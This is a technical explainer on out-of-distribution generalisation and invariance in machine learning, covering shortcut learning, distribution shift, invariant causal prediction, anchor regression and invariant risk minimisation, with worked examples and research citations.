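# Invariance and out-of-distribution generalisation as tests of learned models and their explanations

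## Why does high accuracy on familiar data say so little about what a model has learned?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data that differ systematically from the data it learned from. A relationship between a feature of the input and the target (the quantity the model predicts) is invariant if it stays the same when the place, time or method of data collection changes. A model that uses only invariant relationships has some chance of working in a new setting, because it does not depend on relationships that may fail to hold there. Researchers in computer vision, medicine and language modelling therefore use changes of setting to test both what a model has learned and whether an account of its workings is right.

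To test a model, developers usually collect labelled examples, shuffle them, set some aside and train the model on the rest. They then count the model's errors on the examples they set aside. Because the examples were shuffled, both parts come from the same distribution, so the test data are called in-distribution, or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. An in-distribution test detects whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, and it estimates fairly well how the model will do on more data of the same kind. It does not show which features of the input produced the right answers.

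### A cow on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low error on this collection by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Test photographs from the same collection don't reveal that the network relies on the background, because most of the cows in them also stand on grass, but a photograph of a cow on a beach can reveal it.

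This happens to working systems. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger pictures of cows in different settings. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another beach picture, its most specific animal label was "mammal".

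The same researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, stationary cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network on images from ten locations. It misclassified 19.06% of images that the same cameras took on other days, and 41.04% of images from nine new locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the relative gap widened. Scenery is therefore probably only part of what changes between cameras; lighting and viewing angle also change.

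*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example, a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It was very accurate on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut.

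A bigger test set would not have helped, because two rules that give the same answer on every image from a source get the same score on any number of those images. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) documents real networks that do equally well on familiar data but follow different rules on other data.

### Environments, risk and two kinds of feature

Shuffling the data removes the evidence that would distinguish the rules. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the data separated by environment (some papers say "domain"), meaning the setting in which the data were collected, such as a hospital, country, year or experimental condition. In their example, 80% of the cows stand on pasture in the first environment and 90% in the second.

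The risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected error there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$, where $X^e$ is the input, $Y^e$ the target and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all training examples, pooled across environments. Out-of-distribution generalisation requires low risk even in the worst of all relevant environments, including those that supplied no training data.

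An invented example shows the effect of pooling data from different environments. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on grass in the first environment, compared with 90% of cows and 10% of camels in the second. The rule "grass means cow" is then wrong for 20% of the first environment's pictures and 10% of the second's. Suppose also that the animal's shape, as it appears in the pictures, gives the right answer 80% of the time in every environment. If the two environments are of equal size, the grass rule has an average error of 15% and the shape rule 20%, so ordinary training favours the grass rule if it must choose one. In a third environment, where 10% of cows and 90% of camels stand on grass, the grass rule is wrong 90% of the time and the shape rule still 20%. Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten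 digits, in much the same way.

The training data contained a sign of trouble, because an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. Grass is a spurious feature, which means that it predicts the target in the training data but its relationship to the target changes elsewhere. An animal with a cow's shape is a cow with probability 0.8 in both environments, so shape is an invariant feature, which means that its relationship to the target is the same in every environment under consideration. An invariant predictor is a model that uses only invariant features. Whether a feature is invariant depends on which environments are considered. If both environments had the same share of each animal on grass, grass would also count as invariant.

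### The same problem in hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. The usual score in medical imaging is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

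Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training hospital and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Networks could identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of X-rays from those two systems. To check whether identifying the hospital improved the network's score, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets in which the two hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or a tenfold difference. The tenfold difference raised the score on new images from the training hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

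The evidence is mixed. Networks that Zech and colleagues trained on a single hospital system did about as well on data from Indiana as on data from that system, although Indiana had only 39 positive cases, too few to reveal a modest drop. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, however, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

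### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ changes.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs $p(x)$ change, but the right label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. A vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night is the example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
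- **Label shift:** the frequency of each label, $p(y)$, changes, but the inputs that go with each label, $p(x \mid y)$, do not. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter and looks the same on an X-ray.
- **Concept shift:** the relationship between input and target, $p(y \mid x)$, changes. The same symptoms point to one disease in one country and to another disease elsewhere.

Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on how the input is described. A cow on a beach is still a cow, so the move from pasture to beach is a covariate shift when the input is the whole photograph. For a model that responds only to the ground, the same move is a concept shift, because the relationship between the ground and the label has changed. Much of the research on invariance aims to find a description of the input whose relationship to the target stays the same.

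Hospitals differ in several of these respects at once, which makes a fall in accuracy hard to interpret. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises this objection to a benchmark that compares animals on usual and unusual backgrounds. A model may score lower on the unusual set because the species in it are easier to confuse, regardless of background. Controlled edits give clearer evidence. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images prepared to lack an object but keep its usual surroundings or cues. LLaVA-1.6-7B, a fairly small model that answers questions about images, reported the absent object in 56% to 65% of cases. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) similarly found that current models often still confirmed an object after the experimenters had removed it from the picture.

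### Interventions

An edit that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone has an exact counterpart in the theory of causation. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses this example with two variables:

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := 3X + U_Y,$$

where $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign $:=$ marks a direction: $X$ produces $Y$, and nobody may turn the equation round. An intervention is an outside change to how one variable is produced that leaves the other equations as they were. Setting $X$ to 1 gives $Y$ an average of 3. Setting $Y$ to any value does nothing to $X$, because $Y$ does not occur in the equation for $X$. The correlation between the two variables is the same in both directions and contains no trace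 of this difference.

Each intervention creates a new environment. Suppose an intervention reduces the variance of $U_X$ from 1 to 1/9. The best prediction of $Y$ from its cause $X$ is still $3X$, but the best prediction of $X$ from its effect $Y$ changes from $0.3\,Y$ to about $0.17\,Y$.

Altitude and temperature are a real-world example of the same pattern. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, but temperature should depend on altitude in much the same way in both countries because the physics is the same. The share of high stations among the cold ones, by contrast, depends on where each country put its stations. A thought experiment in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) shows that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Lifting a city into the air would cool it, but turning on the heating in every house would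 not change its altitude.

Machine-learning papers also use "invariance" in another sense. A classifier is invariant to rotation if its output stays the same however an image is turned. The designer knows that transformation in advance and can often build the property into the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons. Invariance across environments means that the relationship between a feature and the target stays the same, and the designer has to discover from data which features have this property. Neither kind of invariance implies the other. A classifier can ignore rotation and still mistake pastures for cows, because grass looks like grass at any angle. A good classifier of handwritten digits must respond to rotation in every environment, or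 it would confuse 6 with 9.

### Testing a model and testing an explanation

Researchers can also try to find out what a network has learned by looking inside it. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Most of the explanations discussed here describe either the activations or the parts of the network that produce them.

A feature attribution scores each pixel or word by how much it contributed to the output. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. It can succeed even if the network doesn't use that property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that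 carries out a particular task. Researchers check a circuit by ablation, which means they remove or neutralise part of the model and see what changes.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A heat map that highlights the cow's head is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network used the grass to identify the cow. Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

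Those proxies can have the same weakness as accuracy. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in the language model GPT-2 that complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They found two circuits that each solved the task perfectly with all other connections set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, so a perfect score on the task's own examples did not single out one mechanism.

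Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard by counting a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, accordingly recommend stress-testing explanations on shifted data. The shift should preserve the mechanism that the explanation names and break the competing shortcuts.

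A shift can therefore test a model or an explanation of it. To test a model, researchers compare its predictions on the new data with the right answers. To test an explanation, they compare what it implies the model will do with what the model does, right or wrong. One can pass while the other fails. If the explanation is that a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, and the classifier then misses a cow on a beach, the model has failed and the explanation has passed. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the reverse in small language models that they trained to match brackets. Researchers study simplified versions of a model in order to explain the original. On familiar bracket patterns, a simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still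 worked almost perfectly, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

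## When does a relationship that holds across environments point to causes?

Economists considered this question well before machine learning researchers did. In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo described testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would give an accurate formula for the car's top speed at each pressure on the throttle. That formula would fail if any working part of the car changed, but the laws of friction and heat that govern the parts would still hold. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change.

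The philosopher James Woodward later built an account of explanation on a similar idea. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that a generalisation explains an outcome only if it would still hold under some range of interventions, because otherwise we couldn't use it to work out what would have happened if the causes had been different. Such a generalisation doesn't have to be a law of nature, and it may fail under other changes.

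Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. If we know the causal equations, we can work out which relationships will still hold after a change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed this by looking for relationships that stay the same across environments and inferring causes from them. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, suggests that this approach had to wait for large and varied datasets, which make invariance much easier to detect.

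### Invariant causal prediction

Suppose that researchers measure a target $Y$ and features $X_1, \dots, X_p$ in several environments. The invariance assumption of Peters and colleagues is that some set $S^*$ of the features has the same relationship to $Y$ in every environment $e$. In the linear version,

$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{j \in S^*} \gamma_j X_j^e + \varepsilon^e,$$

where the intercept $\mu$ and the coefficients $\gamma_j$ do not depend on $e$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the features in $S^*$. The features themselves may have any distribution in each environment.

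The direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption if no environment intervenes on $Y$ itself and no unmeasured variable influences both $Y$ and its causes. Interventions on other variables don't change the equation that produces $Y$ from its direct causes, so the coefficients and the noise distribution stay the same. An unmeasured variable that influenced both $Y$ and its causes would make the noise depend on the features.

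Other sets of causes may fail the invariance test. An indirect cause acts on $Y$ through an intermediate variable, and intervening on that variable can change how the indirect cause relates to $Y$. A set with only some of the direct causes can also fail, because the missing ones may be distributed differently across environments.

Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues propose, has two steps.

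1. For every set of features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that $Y$ has the same relationship to that set in all environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data. It then checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject, and return only the features that belong to all of them.

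If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the returned set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because, if the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection contains only features in $S^*$. A feature outside $S^*$ can therefore be included only if the test wrongly rejects $S^*$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. This bound doesn't depend on how many other sets are tested, so it needs no correction for testing all $2^p$ sets.

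The guarantee covers only false inclusions. The method may still miss causes, and an empty answer always satisfies the guarantee. Peters and colleagues ran simulations with 100 kinds of random linear system and 1,000 datasets for each. With $\alpha$ set to 5%, the rate of false inclusions stayed at or below that level, while the rates of competing methods reached 40% or more. But invariant causal prediction found the exact set of causes most often in only 23 of the 100 kinds of system. A method that infers causal direction from non-Gaussian noise was the most successful in 54.

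### An example with three variables

Consider a target with one cause and one effect:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

where $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and $N_Y$ has variance 1. In the first environment, $X_1$ and $N_2$ both have variance 1. In the second, both have variance 4. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, work through the same system with general variances. With these numbers, the best linear predictions of $Y$ are as follows.

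| Features used | Coefficients, environment 1 | Coefficients, environment 2 | Residual variance, 1 and 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | Fails |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Passes |
| $X_2$ | 2/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 and 20/9 | Fails |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1/2 and 4/5 | Fails |

Only the set $\{X_1\}$ passes, so with enough data the method returns $X_1$. $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, helps predict $Y$ because it is a noisy copy of it. The copy is noisier in the second environment, so the best predictor there gives less weight to $X_2$ and more to $X_1$.

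The result depends on what changes between the environments. Suppose only the variance of $X_1$ rises to 4 and $N_2$ stays as it was. The set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ now passes too, with coefficients of 1/2 and 1/2 and a residual variance of 1/2 in both environments. An invariant relationship can therefore include an effect of the target. The method still returns the right answer, because $X_1$ is the only feature that $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ share.

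Now suppose that only the variance of $N_2$ changes. The variance of $Y$ is then 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes along with $\{X_1\}$. These sets share no features, so the method returns nothing. Because $X_1$ did not change between environments, the data contain no evidence that a stable relationship with $Y$ has to include it.

A third environment shows why the cause is also attractive for prediction. It has the same variances as the first, but $X_2 = -Y + N_2$. The best two-feature predictor from the first environment, $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$, has a mean squared error of 0.5 there and 3.5 in the third. The predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has an error of 1 in all three environments, which is twice the two-feature predictor's error in the first.

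We can also compute the error of any predictor $b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2$ when the sign of $Y$ in the second equation stays positive:

$$(1 - b_1 - b_2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + (1 - b_2)^2 + b_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_2).$$

If both variances can grow without limit, the error stays bounded only when $b_2 = 0$ and $b_1 = 1$, which gives the causal equation. Bühlmann states the general result that, among all linear predictors, the one with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case error across all environments that leave the target's equation unchanged. This result covers only the worst case. Whether causal features predict better on the shifts that occur in practice is an empirical question.

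### Yeast genes and American pupils

Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, where researchers can check the answers by experiment. The dataset contains the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and pooled the deletion strains into another, because a single sample per deletion is too little data for a separate environment.

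The researchers took each gene in turn as the target. To predict whether gene A influences gene B, they needed training data in which A had not been deleted, so they divided the deletion strains into three blocks and withheld the block containing the strain that lacked A. They also excluded any strain that lacked the target gene, because deleting it is an intervention on the target. For each target, they used a standard regression method to select ten candidate genes, then ran the invariance test on sets of up to three of them.

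A prediction counted as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion, so random guessing would get fewer than one in eight right. At a significance level of 0.01, corrected for the number of genes, the method made eight predictions that could be checked against the withheld strains, and six were correct. Each competing method got one or two of its eight top-ranked predictions right, which is no better than guessing.

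Eight predictions are few for a genome of this size. The criterion also accepts indirect effects, so the experiment doesn't show that the method found direct causes. The success rate depended on discarding any target for which no set of genes fitted the invariance hypothesis well. When the researchers relaxed this requirement, the method made 21 checkable predictions and only nine were correct, though that was still far above chance.

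Researchers can also create environments by splitting non-experimental data, provided that the variable they split on isn't an effect of the target. They don't need to know which variables differ between the environments. Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools to study what influences whether a pupil later earns a bachelor's degree. They put pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college in one environment and the rest in the other. The 13 recorded attributes form 8,192 possible sets, of which 1,565 passed. The method's 90% confidence intervals excluded zero for two attributes. A higher achievement test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both results are plausible, but no experiment is available to check them.

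### The premises of the inference

The argument from invariance to causes needs three premises for its answer to be correct:

1. Any unmeasured causes of the target are independent of the measured direct causes, and their combined influence has the same distribution in every environment.
2. No environment changes how the target itself is produced.
3. The statistical test is valid, which requires among other things that the assumed form of the relationship, such as a linear one, is right.

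It follows that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every feature the method returns is a direct cause. A further premise is necessary if the answer is also to be complete:

4. The environments differ enough that, for each direct cause, every set that omits it fails the test.

### Hidden causes

Suppose that an unmeasured variable $H$ influences both a feature $X$ and the target $Y$, so that $X = H + N$ and $Y = X + H$, with $H$ and $N$ independent. The effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but if $H$ and $N$ both have variance 1, regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives a coefficient of 1.5, because $X$ also carries information about $H$. If the variance of $N$ rises to 4 in a second environment, the coefficient falls to 1.2, so $X$ fails the test even though it is a cause of $Y$. The empty set also fails, because the variance of $Y$ rises, so the method returns nothing.

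A hidden cause can also break invariance without influencing any feature. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) gives an example in which the target is the sum of a measured cause, an independent hidden cause and noise. If the average of the hidden cause drifts over time, so does the average of the target at any given value of the measured cause.

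If the method returns no variables, its answer is uninformative but not false. It can also give false answers, although these are usually mild. Peters and colleagues describe a case in which the measured direct cause fails the test and the method returns an indirect cause instead. They prove that, with the usual probability, every variable the method returns is at least an indirect cause of the target. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that causal influences don't exactly cancel each other.

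One way to handle hidden causes is to weaken the test. The original version requires the residual to be independent of the features, which a hidden common cause makes impossible. The weaker version requires only a coefficient $b$ such that $Y - bX$ has the same distribution in every environment. In the example above, $Y - X$ equals $H$, which doesn't change. Any other choice of $b$ leaves some multiple of $N$ in the residual, so the residual's variance differs between the environments. The weaker test therefore identifies the true effect of 1, which regression missed. Peters and colleagues prove a similar result for many features when the second environment adds independent random variation to all of them. However, regression no longer supplies the coefficients, so a computer has to search over possible values.

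Wang and colleagues replace this search by optimisation. They look for coefficients that have the same mean squared error in every environment. To find them, they minimise

$$\max_e R^e(b) + \gamma\,|\mathcal{E}| \left( \max_e R^e(b) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_e R^e(b) \right),$$

where $R^e(b)$ is the risk of coefficients $b$ in environment $e$, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The term in brackets is the gap between the worst risk and the average risk, so a large $\gamma$ forces the risks to be equal. The function has a complicated shape in which ordinary gradient descent could get stuck. Wang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the environments differ only through random disturbances added to the features and these disturbances are varied enough. Hidden common causes are allowed. The method also avoids testing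 every set, a task that is computationally hard in general and that took earlier methods over half an hour with 25 features.

Christiansen and Peters keep the stricter kind of test but assume that the hidden variable takes only a few values, such as two types of vegetation that nobody recorded. The target then follows one of a few regression equations, which must be the same in all environments, though the share of cases that follow each one may change. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because a hidden variable that could take a different value for every observation could account for any change in the data, and every set of features would pass.

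### Changes to the target

Two hospitals that diagnose pneumonia by different criteria violate the premise that no environment changes how the target is produced. In the three-variable example, suppose the second environment also raises the variance of $N_Y$ from 1 to 2. The residual variance for $\{X_1\}$ then changes from 1 to 2, so $\{X_1\}$ fails along with the other three sets.

When its assumptions fail, the method typically claims no causes. Bühlmann notes that under faithfulness, an environment that acts directly on the target makes the test reject every set of predictors once there are enough data. The wrong functional form usually has the same result. With limited data, however, the test may reject the true set and fail to reject a wrong one. The yeast results are consistent with this explanation, since the success rate fell when Peters and colleagues kept genes for which no set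 fitted well.

The study of American pupils is open to the same objection. A nearby college could directly raise a pupil's chance of getting a degree, for example by letting the pupil live at home. The variable used to split the data would then directly affect the target. Peters and colleagues assume that it does not, and argue that if it does, the method will usually miss causes and rarely report false ones.

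They also propose a remedy for cases in which only a few environments affect the target. If researchers can assume that at most $V$ environments do, they can accept any set that passes after they leave out some $V$ environments. The true set then still qualifies, even if nobody knows which ones these are. More wrong sets also qualify, so the answers become less informative.

### Too few environments, or too similar

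With a single environment, every set of variables trivially satisfies the invariance hypothesis, including the empty set, so the method identifies no causes. Adding an environment can only reduce the number of sets that truly satisfy the hypothesis, so the number of causes the method could identify with unlimited data never falls.

Peters and colleagues prove that in linear systems with normally distributed noise, one separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify all direct causes. Each intervention must change the feature's distribution, and setting a feature to its usual average may not be enough. For example, if $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise}$ and $X_3 = -X_2 + \text{noise}$, the direct influence of $X_2$ on $Y$ exactly cancels its influence through $X_3$. If all noise terms have the same distribution, setting either feature to 0 leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, so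 the empty set passes the invariance test even though $Y$ has two causes.

Without such coincidences, a single intervention can suffice, but it must act on a direct cause that all the other direct causes influence. Intervening on an effect of the target shows only that this variable isn't a cause, and intervening on an unrelated variable shows nothing.

Wang and colleagues give a condition that experimenters can use when they design environments. The condition is met if some of the environments can be split into two groups so that the weighted average disturbance is larger in one group than in the other for every feature and every combination of features. The causal coefficients are then the only ones with the same risk in every environment. Two environments are enough for any number of features if one is noisier in all these respects. But if there are three features and three environments,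 and each environment disturbs a different feature by the same amount, the condition fails, and several sets of coefficients have equal risks, only one of which is causal.

With too few environments, invariant causal prediction can miss causes, but it still doesn't return variables that aren't causes. Wrong sets may pass the invariance test, but the true set passes too, and the method keeps only the variables shared by every set that passes. A method that selects a single invariant set or predictor doesn't have this protection. In the variant of the three-variable example where only $X_1$ changes, a method that chose the invariant set with the lower error would select $\{X_1, X_2\}$ over $\{X_1\}$ and wrongly count $X_2$, an effect of the target, as a cause.

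The intersection also makes the method so cautious. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace it with the probability that each set of features is invariant. For each set, they fit one model of the target to the pooled data and a separate model to each environment, then compare how well the two approaches explain the data. The pooled model does about as well as the separate ones if the set is invariant, and worse if it isn't, which lowers the set's probability. Researchers can then use these probabilities to calculate how likely each feature is to belong to the invariant set.

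In simulations with ten features and few environments, the original method usually returned an empty set. The Bayesian method found the exact set more often, but it also wrongly included more features until the number of environments grew. Wu and colleagues then repeated the yeast study with an updated dataset that has 262 samples of ordinary yeast. Their method searched all 6,169 candidate genes for each target, using an approximation that avoids listing every set. It made 371 correct predictions, about 5.5 times as many as their version of the original method, which considered only ten preselected genes per target. It also had the highest precision of the methods they compared.

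If the premises are false and no set is invariant, the original method tends to return nothing, while the Bayesian method concentrates on the set closest to invariance. That set may be useful for prediction, but the theorem about direct causes doesn't apply to it. Wu and colleagues define their target as the invariant features and make no causal claim about them.

### Anchor regression

If a hidden common cause exists and the environment acts directly on the target, it may be impossible to determine the causal effect from the data. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2018 and Bühlmann reviews, instead aims for a predictor that withstands changes of a specified size. The anchor $A$ is a recorded variable, such as the country or time period, that influences the system without being influenced by it. It may affect the features, the hidden variables and the target.

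The method splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts and the remainder, and it gives the first part a weight of $\gamma$. If all variables have mean 0, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]^2\big], \qquad r = Y - X^\top b.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least-squares regression. A larger $\gamma$ penalises coefficients whose errors vary systematically with the anchor. In a linear system, the expression provably equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts that point in the same directions as the anchor's influence in the training data and whose mean square is at most $\gamma$ times that of this influence.

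The earlier example of a hidden common cause shows the trade-off. Let $X = A + H$ and $Y = X + H$, where $A$ is now a recorded anchor and $H$ is still hidden, both with variance 1. The expression becomes $(2 - b)^2 + \gamma(1 - b)^2$. Ordinary regression gives $b = 1.5$, with an error of 0.5 on the training distribution and 2 if the variance of $A$ rises to 7. Setting $\gamma = 7$ gives $b = 1.125$, with errors of about 0.78 and 0.88 respectively. As $\gamma$ grows further, $b$ approaches the causal effect of 1, and the error approaches 1 whatever the variance of $A$.

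Bühlmann's simulations show the same pattern. Anchor regression predicted substantially better than ordinary regression when the test data contained larger shifts than the training data, and slightly worse when they did not. A nonlinear version based on random forests, which average many decision trees, reduced the median error by 23% in one simulation. It doubled the error in another, where the target contained a linear trend that random forests can't extrapolate.

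The protection covers only shifts in averages that the anchor predicts, and only in directions that the training data already show. In the three-variable example, the two environments differ in their variances and every average is 0. An anchor that records the environment therefore predicts no part of the error, and the method gives the same answer as ordinary regression.

A stable prediction also need not be causal. Suppose the anchor also acts on the target directly, so that $Y = X + H + \tfrac12 A$. As $\gamma$ grows, $b$ approaches 1.5. The prediction error is then $\tfrac12 H$, which has the same distribution however much $A$ changes, so the prediction would also pass the weaker test for hidden causes. Yet an intervention that raises $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by only 1. Bühlmann calls variables that anchor regression selects in this way causal in a "diluted" sense. They account for the target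 stably across many disturbances, but their coefficients need not equal their effects.

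## How is a neural network trained to rely on invariant features?

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of the recorded variables. This works if the variables are meaningful quantities, such as the activity of a gene, but not if they are the pixels of a photograph or the words of a text. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and therefore about $10^{236}$ subsets. Even if a computer could test them all, it would be unlikely to find a useful one, because the same pixel can show part of a cow in one photograph and grass in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the causal relationships are between the objects photographed, not between pixels. Words have a similar problem, since "good" means something different after "not".

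Invariant causal prediction can fail when the invariant feature is not one of the recorded variables. In the three-variable example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. Suppose that the instruments record only $A = X_1 + X_2$ and $B = X_1 - X_2$. Both include $X_2$, and no subset of $\{A, B\}$ has the same relationship to $Y$ in both environments, so the method returns nothing. The invariant feature $X_1$ can still be computed as $\tfrac12(A + B)$. Neural networks already compute features from their inputs, so researchers looked for a training objective that favours the invariant ones.

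### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ can be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

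$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

This objective has two levels. The inner level finds the best classifier for a given $\Phi$ in each environment. The outer level searches for the $\Phi$ and $w$ with the lowest total risk among pairs in which $w$ is the best classifier in every environment. In the example of cows and camels, a representation that encodes the animal's shape satisfies this constraint, but one that encodes only whether the animal stands on grass does not, because the best estimate of the chance of a cow differs between environments. Minimising the risk is necessary because a representation that ignores the input can also satisfy the constraint, although it is useless for prediction.

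Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates the constraint in terms of probability. If $w$ can be any function and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the constraint is equivalent to

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X),$$

where $E$ is the environment. In other words, once the features are known, the environment contains no further information about the label.

With squared error the condition is weaker, because only the average of $Y$ for given features has to match across environments. If the variance of $Y$'s own noise changes in the three-variable example, invariant causal prediction rejects $X_1$, but IRM still accepts it because its best coefficient is still 1.

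### From the constraint to a penalty

Solving the inner problem again for every candidate representation is too slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They show that the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment is a poor penalty. Suppose that $\Phi$ outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$. The best classifier compensates for a small $c$ with a large coefficient. With $c = 0.01$, the coefficients for $cX_2$ are 50 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The distance therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, and drops to zero only when $c$ is exactly 0. Training proceeds in small steps, so it would move away from the invariant solution.

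They use the slope of the risk instead, since the slope is zero at the best classifier. They also simplify $w$. Doubling $w$ and halving $\Phi$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so they can fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ be the entire network. The practical version, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

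The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if all outputs were slightly larger or smaller. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

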